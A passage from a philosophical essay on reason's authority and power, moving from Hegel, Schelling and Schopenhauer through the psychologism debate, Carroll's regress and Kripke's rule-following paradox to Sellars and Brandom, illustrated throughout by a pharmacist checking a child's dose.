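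Hegel's main argument is that an ought of this kind depends on never being satisfied. Kant says that finite beings can endlessly approach perfect virtue but never reach it, and Fichte describes moral life as endless striving. If people ever reached the goal, they would have nothing left to strive for, so the moralist seems to need the world to stay bad. This is a good objection to making perfection the goal and then declaring it unreachable, but it has little force against ordinary duties. A debtor who pays what he owes has done what he ought, and the principle that people should pay their debts still holds.

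In the lectures published as *Hegel's Philosophy of History*, Hegel tells his students that reason governs the world and is "not so powerless" as to produce only an ideal. He also describes a mechanism. He distinguishes the content of the world's ultimate purpose, which is freedom, from its realisation. In the excerpt translated as *Reason Governs the World*, he admits that abstract ideas have no power by themselves and that human needs and passions have to carry them out.

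Hegel compares the building of a society to the building of a house. The builders use fire to melt the iron, air to fan the fire and water to drive the wheels that cut the wood. The finished house keeps out wind and rain and resists fire. In the same way, people who pursue their own interests build up a society whose laws restrain those interests. He calls this the cunning of reason.

He grants Hume that passions move people to act, but he thinks that what people build as a result can have a rational order that none of them intended. This view has some merit. Pharmacists want to keep their licences, and politicians want to avoid scandals over dead children, so there are inspections and double checks that stop many bad prescriptions. The fact that a dose is dangerous can then affect what happens even if the person at the counter doesn't care about it. But slave traders also had courts, contracts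 and insurers, so institutions can serve bad ends just as effectively.

Hegel needs to show that history favours what is rational in the long run. He says that philosophy has already proved this and that the study of history confirms it. But he also says that the world looks rational to anyone who looks at it rationally, which makes history a poor test of his claim.

### What is actual

The best-known statement of Hegel's view is in the Preface to *Hegel’s Philosophy of Right*, which he signed in June 1820:

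What is rational is real;
And what is real is rational.

Most translators now write "actual" instead of "real", as Stern (2006) does in *Hegel's Doppelsatz*. Hegel adds that philosophy can't teach the state what it should be and always arrives too late to do so, like the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk.

Hegel was writing after a student had murdered the playwright August von Kotzebue in 1819 and the German governments had responded with censorship and dismissals. According to Karl Rosenkranz's *Life of Hegel*, the student movement's fanaticism and empty slogans appalled Hegel, and he opposed them by stressing the reason already present in the world. But in the Preface he also ridicules the philosopher Jakob Fries, who had already lost his chair for his part in that movement, and says it is not surprising that the government has begun to take an interest in such philosophers.

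Rudolf Haym made the classic case against Hegel in *Hegel und seine Zeit* (1857). He thought the famous sentence gave political conservatism its perfect formula. If whatever is actual is rational, then whoever has won was right to win, and a critic of the existing order has nothing to appeal to. Cowley (2016), in *Rudolf Haym on Hegel's System and English Political Reform*, reports that Haym found the spirit of the Restoration, the conservative period after Napoleon's defeat, throughout Hegel's system. This was easy to believe because, as a review of Haym's book in Die Grenzboten, also titled *Hegel und seine Zeit*, recalls, Prussia had treated Hegelianism as a sort of official philosophy and most philosophy chairs had gone to Hegelians.

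In Butler's terms, Haym accuses Hegel of confusing authority with power. Hegel's view seems to imply that Butler's general gains a right to rule if his regime lasts.

Hegel had answered a similar complaint in 1827, in section 6 of the second edition of his *Encyclopaedia*, by saying that "actual" does not mean "existing". In everyday speech we call any error or evil actual, but something that could just as well not have existed doesn't deserve the name. He asks who could fail to notice that much around him is not as it should be. He had already drawn this distinction in his *Logic*, where, as Tolley explains, actuality is the outward expression of a thing's powers and mere existence is a lesser category. Ferrarin adds that if everything that happened to be were already adequate to its concept, Hegel could not say that someone is not a true friend, as he plainly wants to.

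Other passages also suggest that Hegel did not simply worship the existing order. According to a note printed with the Preface, in matters of right "a thing is not valid because it is". In the *Philosophy of Right*, Hegel attacks Karl Ludwig von Haller, a Swiss conservative who held that God has ordained the rule of the stronger. He also denies that historians can justify a law by explaining how it came about, and points to Roman laws that fitted Roman institutions perfectly and were still unjust. As Herbert Marcuse emphasises, Hegel connected his idea of reason with the French Revolution, which he called a "glorious mental dawn".

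The reply defeats the crude version of the objection, but it also weakens Hegel's own claim. If a thing counts as actual only when it lives up to its concept, then "what is actual is rational" is close to being true by definition, and no tyrant can use it to justify his rule. The other half, that what is rational is actual, still implies that reason succeeds in the world. But a flourishing tyranny couldn't refute it, since Hegel can say that the tyranny merely exists. He needs a way to tell what is rational that doesn't depend on what has succeeded. His account of freedom provides one, but then the authority comes from that account and success adds nothing to it. Stern avoids the problem by reading Hegel's sentence as a defence of rational inquiry in philosophy, with no approval or condemnation of existing states. That would clear Hegel of Haym's charge, but the sentence would no longer support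 the claim that reason has power.

Haym's charge is hardest to answer at the end of the *Philosophy of Right*, where Hegel says that one nation at a time carries the world's development forward and that other nations have no rights against it. He denies that this is the verdict of mere might. But a nation that has just lost a war to the favoured one would find it hard to tell the verdict of reason from that of might, and by Hegel's own account philosophers can explain the difference only afterwards.

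### Schelling on what a thing is and that it is

Ten years after Hegel's death, the Prussian government brought Friedrich Schelling (1775–1854) to Berlin to combat Hegel's influence. Schelling had been Hegel's friend and ally when they were young. Friedrich Engels and Søren Kierkegaard attended his lectures in the winter of 1841–42.

Schelling's central point was that knowing *what* a thing is differs from knowing *that* it is. We can work out by reason what a plant would have to be, but we know only from experience that there are any plants. Likewise, we can work out by reason the structure that a world must have if there is one, but not why there is a world rather than nothing. Schelling called the study of such structures *negative philosophy*, and he thought that Hegel had done it well but then mistaken it for an account of reality. Hegel moves from logic to nature by saying that the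 Idea freely releases itself into nature, and Schelling objected that a concept can't do this.

A Hegelian can reply that Hegel never tried to deduce the existence of particular things. Hegel made fun of his contemporary Wilhelm Traugott Krug, who had challenged the idealists to deduce his pen. But Hegel did hold that the world as a whole realises the Idea, and Schelling was right that no analysis of the Idea could establish this.

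Schelling wanted to supplement negative philosophy with a *positive philosophy*, which begins with something that exists before all thought and tries to show from experience that it is God. On this view, the power to be lies in a free act that reason can understand only once it has happened. This claim goes further than his distinction allows. Schelling shows that we can't infer existence from a concept, but it doesn't follow that concepts play no part in making things exist, or that only a will can make them exist. An architect's plan doesn't prove that there is a house, but it may help to bring one about, because the architect and the builders follow it.

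### Schopenhauer's reversal

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) had already gone further in *The World as Will and Representation*, which appeared at the end of 1818. He starts from the fact that we each know our own body in two ways. I can see my arm rise, as I might see anyone's, but I also know the movement from inside, as willing. Schopenhauer says that the willing doesn't cause the movement, because they are the same event. He then supposes that everything else in nature also has an inside, and that this too is will, though mostly unconscious.

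Schopenhauer holds that we can ask for reasons only within the world as it appears to us. A man can say why he went to the shop, but not why he wills at all. Each particular act therefore has a purpose, but willing as a whole has none. The intellect comes later, in animals that have to find their food, and it serves the will. In the second volume (1844) he compares the will to a strong blind man carrying on his shoulders a lame man who can see, the intellect. This resembles Moynihan's idea of intelligence as mere power.

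He supports the comparison with observations that don't depend on his metaphysics. Thinking tires us, but willing doesn't. We often discover what we had been hoping for only when the news arrives and we feel relieved. And people adding up their accounts more often make mistakes in their own favour, even when they don't intend to cheat.

The accounts illustrate well how desire bends judgment, but they also count against Schopenhauer's view. Whether a sum is mistaken depends on the rules of arithmetic, not on what the person adding it up wants. So even if the intellect serves the will, the will doesn't decide what counts as reasoning correctly. Schopenhauer also allows that a few people, such as saints, come to see through the will's striving and stop willing. It is hard to see how their insight could end their willing if the intellect were only the will's servant, and he himself treats it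 as an exception that needs special explanation.

Schopenhauer denies that reason has any authority of its own in morality. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he argues that "ought" has meaning only in relation to threatened punishment or promised reward. He says Kant's unconditional ought is a divine command with God removed. But a robber also threatens his victim, and we don't normally say that she has a duty to hand over her purse.

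### Whether authority produces, requires or lacks power

The compliant pharmacist knows that the dose is wrong and dispenses it anyway. Hegel thinks that authority produces power, though not necessarily in every case. He would see the pharmacist's failure as the kind of accident a rational society learns to prevent, and would look for reason's power in the laws and inspections that catch most such failures. Schopenhauer thinks that authority requires power, because it makes no sense to say that the pharmacist ought to refuse unless someone can punish or reward him.

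Schelling's distinction implies that authority lacks power. The dosing rule specifies what a correct dose would be, but reasoning about the rule cannot bring into existence a pharmacist who follows it.

For Fichte, the pharmacist is answerable because other people have called on him to act and he can understand them. Authority therefore requires that he be able to respond, but not that he comply. Where others need to be sure that he will comply, Fichte adds coercion from outside. This account fits the case best, since it explains why the pharmacist is at fault without claiming that the reason was bound to move him. But Fichte says only that a person who hears a summons "is to determine itself in consequence of" it. He does not explain how the careful pharmacist, looking at the same figure, comes to put the bottle back on the shelf.

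## Why being correct is not the same as behaving regularly

Fichte, Hegel and Schelling disagreed about what authority can do, but they all thought it was more than a fact about how people's minds happen to work. By the 1880s many German philosophers no longer believed this about logic. They held that its laws describe how human beings think, a view critics called *psychologism*. If they were right, logic has authority over us only in the sense that our minds follow its laws, and the same might be true of the arithmetic used to calculate a child's dose.

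Theodor Lipps argued in 1880 that the rules for thinking correctly are the laws that thinking follows when habit and preference don't disturb it, in a passage that Edmund Husserl quotes in *Logische Untersuchungen* (fifth edition, 1968). Lipps reasons that to think correctly is to think of things as they are, but that when we say things are certainly so, we mean only that the nature of our minds doesn't let us think of them in any other way. He concludes that logic is either the "physics of thought" or nothing.

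Kant's followers answered that logic concerns how we ought to think, not how we do. Lipps's side replied that correct thinking is still a kind of thinking, and psychologists can find out what produces it. To refute them, someone had to show that correctness isn't a psychological property.

### Truth and what people take to be true

Hermann Lotze had already given a reason to distinguish being correct from behaving regularly in his *Logik* (1874). He points out that we call things real in several senses. A stone exists, an event happens, a relation obtains, and a proposition *holds*, or is valid. Lotze thinks we can't explain validity in terms of existence. A person's thought of Pythagoras's theorem occurs at a particular place and time, but it makes no sense to ask where the theorem is or when it began. Lotze believes Plato meant that his Ideas are valid, and that readers took him to describe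 a second world of things because Greek had no word for validity.

Critics found such claims extravagant. Christoph Sigwart, replying to Husserl's later version, called it "sheer mythology" to suppose that there are sentences nobody has thought, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007). The planets moved in accordance with the law of gravity long before Newton, but Sigwart held that nothing was true or false about their movements until somebody made a judgment. We can grant him this without giving up much, because once Newton has made the judgment, whether he is right depends on how the planets move and not on his having made it.

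Gottlob Frege, the mathematician who founded modern logic, distinguished being true from being taken to be true in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893, translated 2013). A psychological law can specify when people accept a judgment, but not when the judgment is true, because everybody may accept something false. He especially criticized the logician Benno Erdmann, whom he accused of equating truth with general agreement. Even if a misprint convinced every pharmacist in the country that 15 times 20 is 3,000, they would all be wrong.

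Lipps could reply that a misprint is the sort of disturbance he excludes. So Frege imagines beings whose ordinary, undisturbed thinking contradicts our laws of logic. Erdmann had allowed that our laws might be necessary only for human beings, so a psychological logician can record only that one set of laws holds for these beings and another for us. Frege says he would call their thinking a new kind of madness. He also wants to ask which of us is right, and that question makes no sense if a law of logic only describes how some species thinks.

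Calling the beings mad doesn't prove them wrong, since they could say the same of us. Frege admits that nobody can give a logical justification of the most basic logical laws. He adds that saying our nature forces us to accept these laws is psychology or biology rather than justification. His argument therefore shows only that anyone who thinks there is a question about who is right already distinguishes the laws of logic from habits of thought.

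Frege thinks the laws of logic describe what is the case, as the laws of geometry do, and that we can turn any such law into an instruction to think in accordance with it. He holds that logic has authority over our thinking because its laws are true, and he does not rest his case on the difference between *is* and *ought*.

In 1905, the Austrian philosopher Wilhelm Jerusalem argued that two species built in completely different ways can't share any judgments. If he is right, Frege's beings would not contradict us, because they would be thinking about something else in words that look like ours. Two judgments with different contents can both be true, so this doesn't make truth relative to a species. But it does show that Frege needs a fact about what the beings mean before he can call them mad.

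### A machine that gets its sums right

Husserl, who later founded phenomenology, attacked psychologism at much greater length. In the first volume of *Logical Investigations* (1900), he imagines a being who can never make contradictory judgments in a single train of thought and never draws an invalid conclusion. Some causal laws must explain why it thinks so well, but Husserl denies that they are the laws of logic.

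He compares the being to a calculating machine. Natural laws determine which figures appear, and the figures agree with arithmetic. But a physical explanation of how the machine works will refer to mechanics, not arithmetic. The pharmacy cabinet with a built-in scale is a machine of this kind. Its circuits explain why it displays 300 when a 20 kg child stands on the scale. If a loose wire made it display 310, the same physical laws would explain that figure equally well, and we couldn't tell from those laws alone that it was a mistake.

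Husserl allows that human thinking might work in a similar way to the machine, with one train of thought checking another. Even then, he says, evaluating a thought and explaining what caused it would be different tasks. For example, a causal explanation has to mention the state the machine started in, but that state has no bearing on whether 300 is the right answer. Kant needed a freedom that no turnspit could have, whereas Husserl's distinction would hold even if the careful pharmacist's brain were as mechanical as the cabinet.

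Arithmetic explains more than Husserl suggests. An engineer who wants to explain why the cabinet is useful to a pharmacy, and not just why its display lit up, has to mention multiplication. Dallas Willard's *A Realist Analysis of the Relationship Between Logic and Experience* develops Husserl's view in this direction. Willard holds that the laws of logic explain how algorithms that mirror them can advance knowledge, even though the algorithms run by purely mechanical steps.

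Husserl also grants that a person's *judgment* about a law can affect how she thinks. When the careful pharmacist reminds herself of the dosing rule, her reminder is an event with causes and effects, but the rule itself is not an event. Husserl thinks that people who confuse the two come to see the laws of logic as causes of thought.

Husserl argued that logical laws can't be psychological because logic is exact and psychology is vague. Moritz Schlick replied in 1910 that inferences result from psychological processes, so we could as well conclude that some psychological laws are exact. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the argument from the calculating machine, since the machine's mechanics can be as exact as anyone likes.

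Husserl also argued that nobody would ever commit a fallacy if the laws of inference were laws of human thinking. The Dutch psychologist Gerardus Heymans denied this, saying that people who seem to reason badly have misunderstood the premises but reason perfectly well from what they took them to be. This is probably true of many mistakes. But if Heymans says it about all of them, no mistake could count against his view. He would also need a way to find out what a person took the premises to mean without already assuming that she reasons well.

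### Why a rule can't be one more premise

Suppose we accept that rules of inference are not descriptions of what thinkers do. We might then picture a rule as a truth that the thinker knows and adds to her other information. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, showed what is wrong with this picture in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a three-page dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise takes a piece of reasoning from Euclid, roughly as follows:

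(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

(B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.

(Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B. He doesn't yet accept a further claim:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

He challenges Achilles to force him, logically, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, and he does so readily, as long as Achilles writes it in his notebook with the others. Achilles now says that Z follows from A, B and C. But that is another conditional, and the Tortoise might accept the three premises without having seen that it is true. So Achilles writes it down:

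(D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and asks what happens if he still refuses to accept Z. Achilles says Logic would take him "by the throat" and tell him he has no choice. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so Achilles enters as E the statement that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

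Carroll doesn't say where Achilles went wrong, but the mistake came near the start, when Achilles agreed that a reader who accepts A and B but not C is under no logical necessity to accept Z. That is false, because Z follows from A and B alone. C is true, but the argument is valid without it. If the argument had needed C, it would have needed D for the same reason, and then E. So if people had to accept every rule as a premise before using it, they could never infer anything.

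Husserl drew the distinction that Achilles needed when he answered the charge that psychologists who try to explain logic must argue in a circle. In German, to infer *nach* a rule is to infer in accordance with it, while to infer *aus* a rule is to use it as a premise. Husserl remarks that many artists create beautiful works without knowing any aesthetics, and that scientists can likewise construct proofs without consulting logic.

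The Tortoise's challenge also depends on an ambiguity in "force". He would be logically wrong to reject Z, and in that sense he has to accept it, but it doesn't follow that anything will make him accept it. When Achilles says that logic will take the Tortoise by the throat, he is trying to turn logic's authority into the power to make him accept Z by adding another line to the notebook. Similarly, a longer manual wouldn't help a pharmacist who knows the dosing rule and the child's weight but can't see what dose follows from them.

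*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi 2017) reports that nobody responded to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though logicians had taken up another of his paradoxes at once. Philosophers have since drawn many morals from the dialogue. Peter Winch draws one of the most natural in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), where he says that learning to infer means learning to *do* something, not just learning how propositions are related.

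### What the thinker has to add

Even if inferring is something we do and not something we know, Paul Boghossian argues in *What is Inference?* (2014) that it takes more than a reliable habit of passing from some beliefs to others. He imagines a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man hasn't inferred the second from the first.

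Boghossian concludes that inference must meet what he calls the *taking condition*. A thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. The careful pharmacist takes the child's weight and the dosing rule to support 300 mg, but the depressed man doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering. The condition also explains why we can criticise people for their inferences. Someone who takes a bad premise as support has made a mistake, while a man with gloomy associations may only be unlucky.

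But if taking premises to support a conclusion is *believing* that they do, the Tortoise's regress returns. The belief that A and B support Z is very close to C. The thinker would have to get from A, B and this belief to Z, and if that step is an inference, the taking condition applies to it too. She would then need another belief, that A, B and the first belief support Z, and so on.

Crispin Wright would drop the condition. He thinks it is enough that the thinker accepts the conclusion for the reason that the premises give. This avoids the regress, but it doesn't explain how accepting something *for* a reason differs from merely being caused to accept it, which the condition was supposed to explain. Boghossian keeps the condition and treats inferring as following a rule, but he finds that he can't explain rule-following in simpler terms. He suggests that we may have to accept the notion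 as basic.

Less mysteriously, taking may be a readiness to behave in certain ways rather than a belief. On this view, the pharmacist takes the weight to support her figure in the sense that she would withdraw the figure if a colleague showed her that it didn't follow. This doesn't start a regress, because a readiness isn't a premise. But it is a fact about what she would do, and Saul Kripke famously argued that such facts can't determine which rule anyone is following.

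### Plus and quus

Kripke presents the argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), as one that struck him when he read Wittgenstein. He supposes that he has never added numbers as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, because everyone has done only finitely many sums. Somebody now asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, *quus*, which Kripke writes with a circled plus sign and defines like this:

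x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus both give 5 for 2 and 3, and 112 for 56 and 56. They give different answers only when one of the numbers is 57 or more, so they agree on every sum that Kripke has ever done. If he meant quus, the answer that fits his past meaning is 5, and by answering 125 he has changed what he means without noticing. Nobody believes this, but Kripke asks what fact about him makes it false.

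His past answers fit both functions, so they don't settle which one he was following. This defeats the simplest form of the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. Brandom calls this view regularism and rejects it. A finite stretch of behaviour is regular in indefinitely many ways, so we can't say which regularity someone was keeping to until we know which rule he was following.

Kripke can't answer the sceptic by saying that he was following instructions and not just producing numbers, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instructions. Kripke learned to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, put them together and count the result. But he has only ever counted heaps of limited size, so the sceptic can suggest that by "count" he meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more marbles in it, in which case the result is 5. Any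 further instruction would contain words that the sceptic could reinterpret too. Kripke would have to keep adding interpretations, which is the same regress as Carroll's, where Achilles kept adding premises.

Appealing to the greater simplicity of plus does not answer the sceptic either. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic claims that there is no fact here for the hypotheses to be about.

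### What someone would have answered

The obvious reply is that Kripke was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked him, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. He may therefore have meant plus because of what he would have said if asked.

Kripke makes three objections to the view that a person's dispositions determine what he means by "plus". First, people's dispositions are finite, whereas addition covers all numbers, including some so long that a person would die before he could read them out. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that a man regularly forgets to carry. To add 68 and 57, he adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, adds 6 and 5, and gets 115. If he means whatever function matches his dispositions, he hasn't made a mistake, but has correctly worked out some function other than addition. Finally, Kripke says that we can tell from a person's dispositions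 what he *will* answer, while what he means by "plus" is supposed to determine what he *should* answer.

The same difficulty arises for machines. We might build a machine that adds and say that it embodies the right function. But gears slip, wires melt, and a real machine stops giving answers once the numbers get large enough. We call the slipping gear a fault because the designer didn't want it to slip. If another designer had wanted it to, the same machine would be working perfectly. So when we call a machine broken, we presuppose a standard that we can't infer from its behaviour. If the pharmacy's cabinet opened at 3,000 mg, its locking mechanism would be doing what a mechanism in that state does, but the cabinet would be broken because somebody installed it to stay shut.

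Defenders of dispositional theories of meaning often appeal to ideal conditions. They say that someone who forgets to carry when adding 68 and 57 still means plus, because he would answer 125 if he were attentive, had unlimited memory and lived long enough. Kripke doubts that we know what a person would do with a brain large enough for that, and says that for all we know he might go mad. We could stipulate that conditions are ideal when people answer as they mean to, but then we would be using the notion of meaning to explain meaning.

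Jerry Fodor, who defended a causal theory of meaning, thought this objection proved too much. He pointed out that physicists use laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. That answers the point about enormous numbers fairly well, but it helps less with mistakes. Physicists can explain independently why real gases depart from the ideal, for instance because their molecules take up space. But when we say that forgetting to carry is interference, and not part of the function the man is computing, we seem to rely on our knowledge that he is trying to add.

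We could try to avoid this by including his dispositions to correct himself. If he checked the sum with marbles, he would find 125 and cross out 115, so 115 counts as a slip. This is the best version of the view, and it fits how we treat people, but it works only for errors that people would correct. Many gamblers go on believing that a run of red makes black more likely, however often someone takes them through the reasoning. If what they would say after checking fixes what they mean by "likely", their belief is correct.

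Kripke answers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that nothing about a person considered in isolation makes it true that he means addition by "plus". Other people are entitled to say that he does if his answers agree with theirs often enough. Kripke does not claim that the correct answer is whatever the community gives, since that would repeat Erdmann's view, and the whole community could make the same mistake. But then other people's being entitled to say that he means addition doesn't explain what makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57.

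### What it was for

Ruth Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looks for the standard of correctness in evolution. To intercept a passing female, a male hoverfly has to turn through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his retina. We can invent a "quoverfly" rule that fits everything male hoverflies have ever done and differs from the ordinary rule only at a speed none of them has encountered. Millikan says that the fly's purpose is still to conform to the ordinary rule, because that rule explains how his ancestors caught females and left descendants, while the exception in the quoverfly rule adds nothing to the explanation.

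This account improves on the appeal to dispositions. A fly that misses its target has failed at something, even if most flies miss most of the time, and we can say so without supposing that anyone designed it. Millikan can also appeal to simplicity where Kripke couldn't, because she is asking what explains a piece of history, and there is a fact about that. Although our ancestors didn't survive by adding 68 and 57, Millikan argues that we inherited general capacities to learn, and that these capacities give new purposes to what they produce, so someone who learns addition acquires the purpose of adding.

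Correctness is harder to explain by biological purpose. Suppose that sick people who overestimated their chances of recovery tended to do better, and that we have inherited the tendency for this reason. A patient who is certain she will be well by Friday may then be wrong even though the tendency is working as it should. Millikan can answer that the tendency depends on other mechanisms, which fix what the belief is about. But then biological function explains what the patient believes, while her health on Friday determines whether she is right. So even if Millikan is right about meaning, Frege's distinction remains. Her account challenges the stronger claim that no natural fact could fix the standard by which we judge an answer. Kripke argued only against particular candidates for such a fact, and he didn't consider function in this form.

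### Whether correctness gives anyone a reason

In *Oughts and Thoughts*, Anandi Hattiangadi (2007) questions the assumption behind Kripke's third objection. She accepts that if someone means plus, 125 is the correct answer and 5 is not, but she denies that he therefore *ought* to say 125. He may be joking, or lying to a thief who wants the combination of his safe. If he wants to give the true answer, he should say 125, but only in the sense that someone who wants to catch a train should leave now. On her view, a correct answer is just one that meets a certain condition, as a child may meet the height requirement for a fairground ride. She argues that the sceptic can't reach his conclusion without the stronger assumption that what we mean determines what we ought to do, and she concludes that there must be a fact about what people mean.

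Her criticism applies to much of what people say about rules. An obsolete dosing rule also makes some doses correct and others incorrect, but no pharmacist ought to follow it. So saying that 3,000 mg is incorrect by the current rule doesn't give the compliant pharmacist a reason to refuse. His reason is that the syrup may harm the child's liver, and a rule deserves his attention only if it reflects facts like that one.

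Her view is less convincing about belief than about speech. A man who thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 can say "5" for a bet, but no amount of money could get him to believe it. If he did believe it, he couldn't defend himself by saying he had never cared about the truth.

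## Sapience as a standing among those who give reasons

If a man believes that 68 plus 57 is 125, other people can ask him why he thinks so and criticise him if he is wrong. Some philosophers think that having reasons consists mostly in being open to such questions. On their view, having a reason is a status like owing money, which a person needs a brain to acquire but which isn't located in the brain.

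### The space of reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave this view its best-known image in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). In section 36, he says that when we call a person's state knowledge, we are "placing it in the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it empirically. Saying that a woman knows it is raining credits her with being able to justify what she says, whereas saying that she has a temperature of 39 degrees describes her.

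Sellars considers someone who reliably says "This is green" when she looks at green things in ordinary light. A thermometer is just as reliable about temperature, but Sellars thinks her words express knowledge only if she recognises their authority herself. She has to know that her saying "This is green" in such light is a good sign that something green is there, so nobody could know only one thing.

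This seems to start a regress. She would need earlier observations to learn that her reports are reliable, but she could have made those observations only if she already knew that her reports were reliable. Sellars replies that she didn't need to know anything on the earlier occasions. As a small child she just said "green" at the right times. She now remembers those times and can cite them as evidence.

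That saves the account, but a three-year-old surely knows that her shoes are red, and she can't defend her reliability as an observer. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, asks less of a knower. His example is people who can sort newly hatched chicks by sex without knowing how they do it. An onlooker who knows their record can treat them as entitled to their verdicts, even if they can't defend those verdicts themselves. But Brandom argues that not all knowledge could be like this, because somebody has to be able to vouch for the sorters. His view seems better, and it already makes knowing depend partly on how other people may treat the knower.

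### Bees, clocks and children

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars asked how anyone could learn to follow the rules of a language. If the rules are sentences, a learner has to understand them before she can obey them, so she must already know a language. Saying that speakers only *conform* to the rules would avoid this problem, but someone can conform to rules by accident. A toddler who pushes chess pieces about may make a legal move without playing chess.

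Sellars's example of a case in between is the dance of the honeybee. A bee returning from a clover field turns and wiggles in a pattern that guides other bees to the flowers. Each wiggle occurs because of its place in the dance, since bees that moved this way found more food and left more descendants. (Millikan later gave the same kind of explanation for the hoverfly's behaviour.) Sellars calls such behaviour *pattern-governed*. It differs from the toddler's lucky move because the pattern helps to explain it, and from obedience to a rule because the bee has no grasp of the pattern.

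Children learn to speak in a similar way, with their parents in the place of natural selection. The parents praise a child for saying "red" when she sees a tomato and correct her when she says it of grass, but unlike natural selection, they have the pattern in mind. In a 1969 paper, Sellars added a distinction between rules about what someone ought to do and rules about how things ought to be. A clock ought to strike on the quarter hour, but the duty to make sure it does belongs to whoever looks after it. The pharmacy cabinet ought to lock at 3,000 mg in the same sense. At first the child also ought to say "red" only in this sense, but she grows up to be one of the people who correct others and themselves.

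According to Sellars, a competent speaker can do three kinds of things with a word. The careful pharmacist looks at the scale and thinks "20 kilograms", which takes her from the world into language. She infers that the dose is 300 mg, which is a move within language. Then she puts the bottle back on the shelf, which takes her from language back into the world.

### What the parrot lacks

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom distinguishes sentience, the capacity we share with cats to be awake and aware of things around us, from sapience, which is understanding. He imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot sorts red things from others as well as any person does. But sorting doesn't require understanding, since an iron bar also sorts environments, by rusting in wet ones and not in dry ones, and nobody thinks the bar has a concept of wetness.

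The parrot doesn't understand what follows from its own words. When a person calls a tomato red, her claim implies that it is coloured and rules out its being green all over, and she can offer its being red as a reason to think that it's ripe. Brandom concludes that nobody can have just one concept, because to understand "red" a speaker needs other concepts to infer to and from.

We could train the parrot to squawk "coloured" after "red". It would then make two noises in a regular order, but, like Boghossian's depressed man, it wouldn't take the first to support the second. Brandom therefore needs to explain what it is to treat the step from "red" to "coloured" as *correct*.

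Regularism can't explain correctness, because of cases like plus and quus. Brandom also rejects *regulism*, his name for the view that something is correct only if it accords with an explicit rule that people could consult. People would need a further rule to apply each rule, much as Achilles needed ever more premises.

Brandom thinks norms begin in practice, with people who treat each other's performances as right or wrong before anyone has put a rule into words. He imagines a community where people may enter a certain hut only if they carry a leaf from a particular tree, and the others beat anyone who goes in without one. They might instead punish an offender by barring him from the weekly festival, so that breaking one norm changes what he may do under another.

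His example of how someone can acquire a status is the old practice of taking the queen's shilling. A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted. Recruiters would buy a man drinks in a tavern and hand him a shilling, and the next day he would find out that he was a soldier. He needn't have made anything like a decision to join up. He was committed because the army could now court-martial him if he left.

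### A telephone call about the dose

Brandom calls the two basic statuses commitment and entitlement. A speaker's commitment is what she becomes answerable for when she makes a claim, which includes the claim itself and whatever follows from it, whether or not she has noticed what follows. Her entitlement is her right to make the claim. Brandom borrows David Lewis's idea that people in a conversation keep score, and has them keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements.

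Suppose that the careful pharmacist telephones the doctor before she has done her sum. He tells her that 3,000 mg is the right dose. She then looks at the scale and objects that a 20 kg child should get 300 mg. He checks his notes, admits that he wrote a nought too many and accepts her figure. An onlooker who trusts the scale could keep score like this:

| Move | The doctor | The pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
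| He claims that 3,000 mg is right | Gains a commitment to that dose, and so to 125 ml of the weaker syrup. Has entitlement by default | Gains an entitlement to repeat the claim and to refer doubters to him |
| She challenges him with the child's weight | Keeps the commitment but loses the entitlement unless he can defend it | Gains commitments to the weight and to 300 mg, with entitlement from the scale and the rule. Loses the entitlement to repeat his claim |
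| He retracts and accepts her figure | Loses the commitment to 3,000 mg. Gains a commitment to 300 mg, with entitlement from her | Keeps her commitments and her entitlement, and no longer has a rival claim to answer |

The doctor starts with entitlement because Brandom doesn't require people to justify every claim before making it. If he did, nobody could make a first claim. A claim stands until somebody has a reason to question it. The pharmacist questions this one by making a claim of her own, so she has to be ready to defend that too.

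Each person keeps their own score, and none is official. A customer who left before the challenge would still believe that the doctor was entitled to his figure. After doing her sum, the pharmacist keeps two accounts of the doctor. In one she records what he would acknowledge, that the child should have 3,000 mg. In the other she records what this amounts to given the facts as she sees them, that the child should have ten times the usual dose. He would never have put it that way, but she can truthfully say it of him.

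Brandom extends the idea to action, denying that every reason for acting depends on something the agent wants. A bank employee may reason that he is going to work, so he will put on a tie. Anyone who knows the bank's rules can hold him to that inference, whether or not he likes ties. Others can likewise hold the compliant pharmacist to refusing the prescription, because he acknowledges the dose and has taken on the job.

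Scorekeeping works less well for the clerk, who turns the customer away out of dislike and reads the figure afterwards. He is then as entitled as the careful pharmacist to say that the dose is too high. The onlooker can record that he acquired this entitlement late. But if he had read the figure first and still refused out of dislike, his score would match the pharmacist's, and to tell them apart the onlooker would need to know what made him refuse.

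### Kant and Hegel as Brandom reads them

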